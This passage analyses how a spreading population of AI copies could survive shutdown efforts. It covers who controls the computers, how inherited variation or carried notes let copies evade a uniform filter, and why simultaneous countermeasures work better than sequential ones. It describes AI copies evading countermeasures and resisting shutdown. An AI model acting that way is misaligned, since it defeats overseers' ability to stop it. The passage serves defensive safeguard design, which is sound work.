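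Whether an AI population can be shut down depends more on who controls its computers than on how many forms it could take. Exact copies, which do not evolve, could spread as fast as an evolving population and be hard to shut down once dispersed. An open-ended population might be easy to stop if it runs only on one operator's computers.

### Why variation can defeat a uniform countermeasure

Evolution matters once defenders start removing copies. Suppose they apply the same filter everywhere to a million copies, and one copy in 1,000 has a difference that lets it past the filter. The filter removes 999,000 copies, but the remaining 1,000 can grow back to a million in 20 days. The same filter will no longer work because their descendants inherit the difference. Cadotte compares this to antimicrobial drugs that kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to cause later infections.

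A filter might also miss 1,000 exact copies, for example because their devices were switched off that day. These copies would grow back just as quickly, but their descendants would inherit no resistance, so a second use of the filter would again remove nearly all of them. A person could still release a modified version, however, and copies on devices that the filter never reaches would survive every time.

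An AI population could still evolve even if its weights could not change, because copies with identical weights can carry different notes, tools or instructions. In Zhou and Freeman's test, notes improved later copies without changing the model. If some notes happened to help copies survive a countermeasure, selection could spread those notes.

Variation also slows growth when a lineage loses most of its offspring to errors. But changes that a language model writes are much more likely to work than random copying errors, so an AI lineage might produce resistant variants while losing far fewer offspring.

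Defenders can respond by using different countermeasures at the same time. If one copy in 1,000 resists the first of two filters, and one in 1,000 independently resists the second, only about one in a million resists both. Using the filters one after the other is less effective if the population can recover in between. In a population of a million, the first filter leaves about 1,000 resistant copies, which grow back to a million. The second then leaves about 1,000 of their descendants, all resistant to both.

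Combining filters has no advantage if one inherited trait defeats both. Even if the combination works as planned, the single expected survivor could become about 1,000 copies in another 20 days. Cadotte therefore recommends judging a safeguard by how much it reduces the population at first, which lineages survive it, and how many new descendants can still enter the population.
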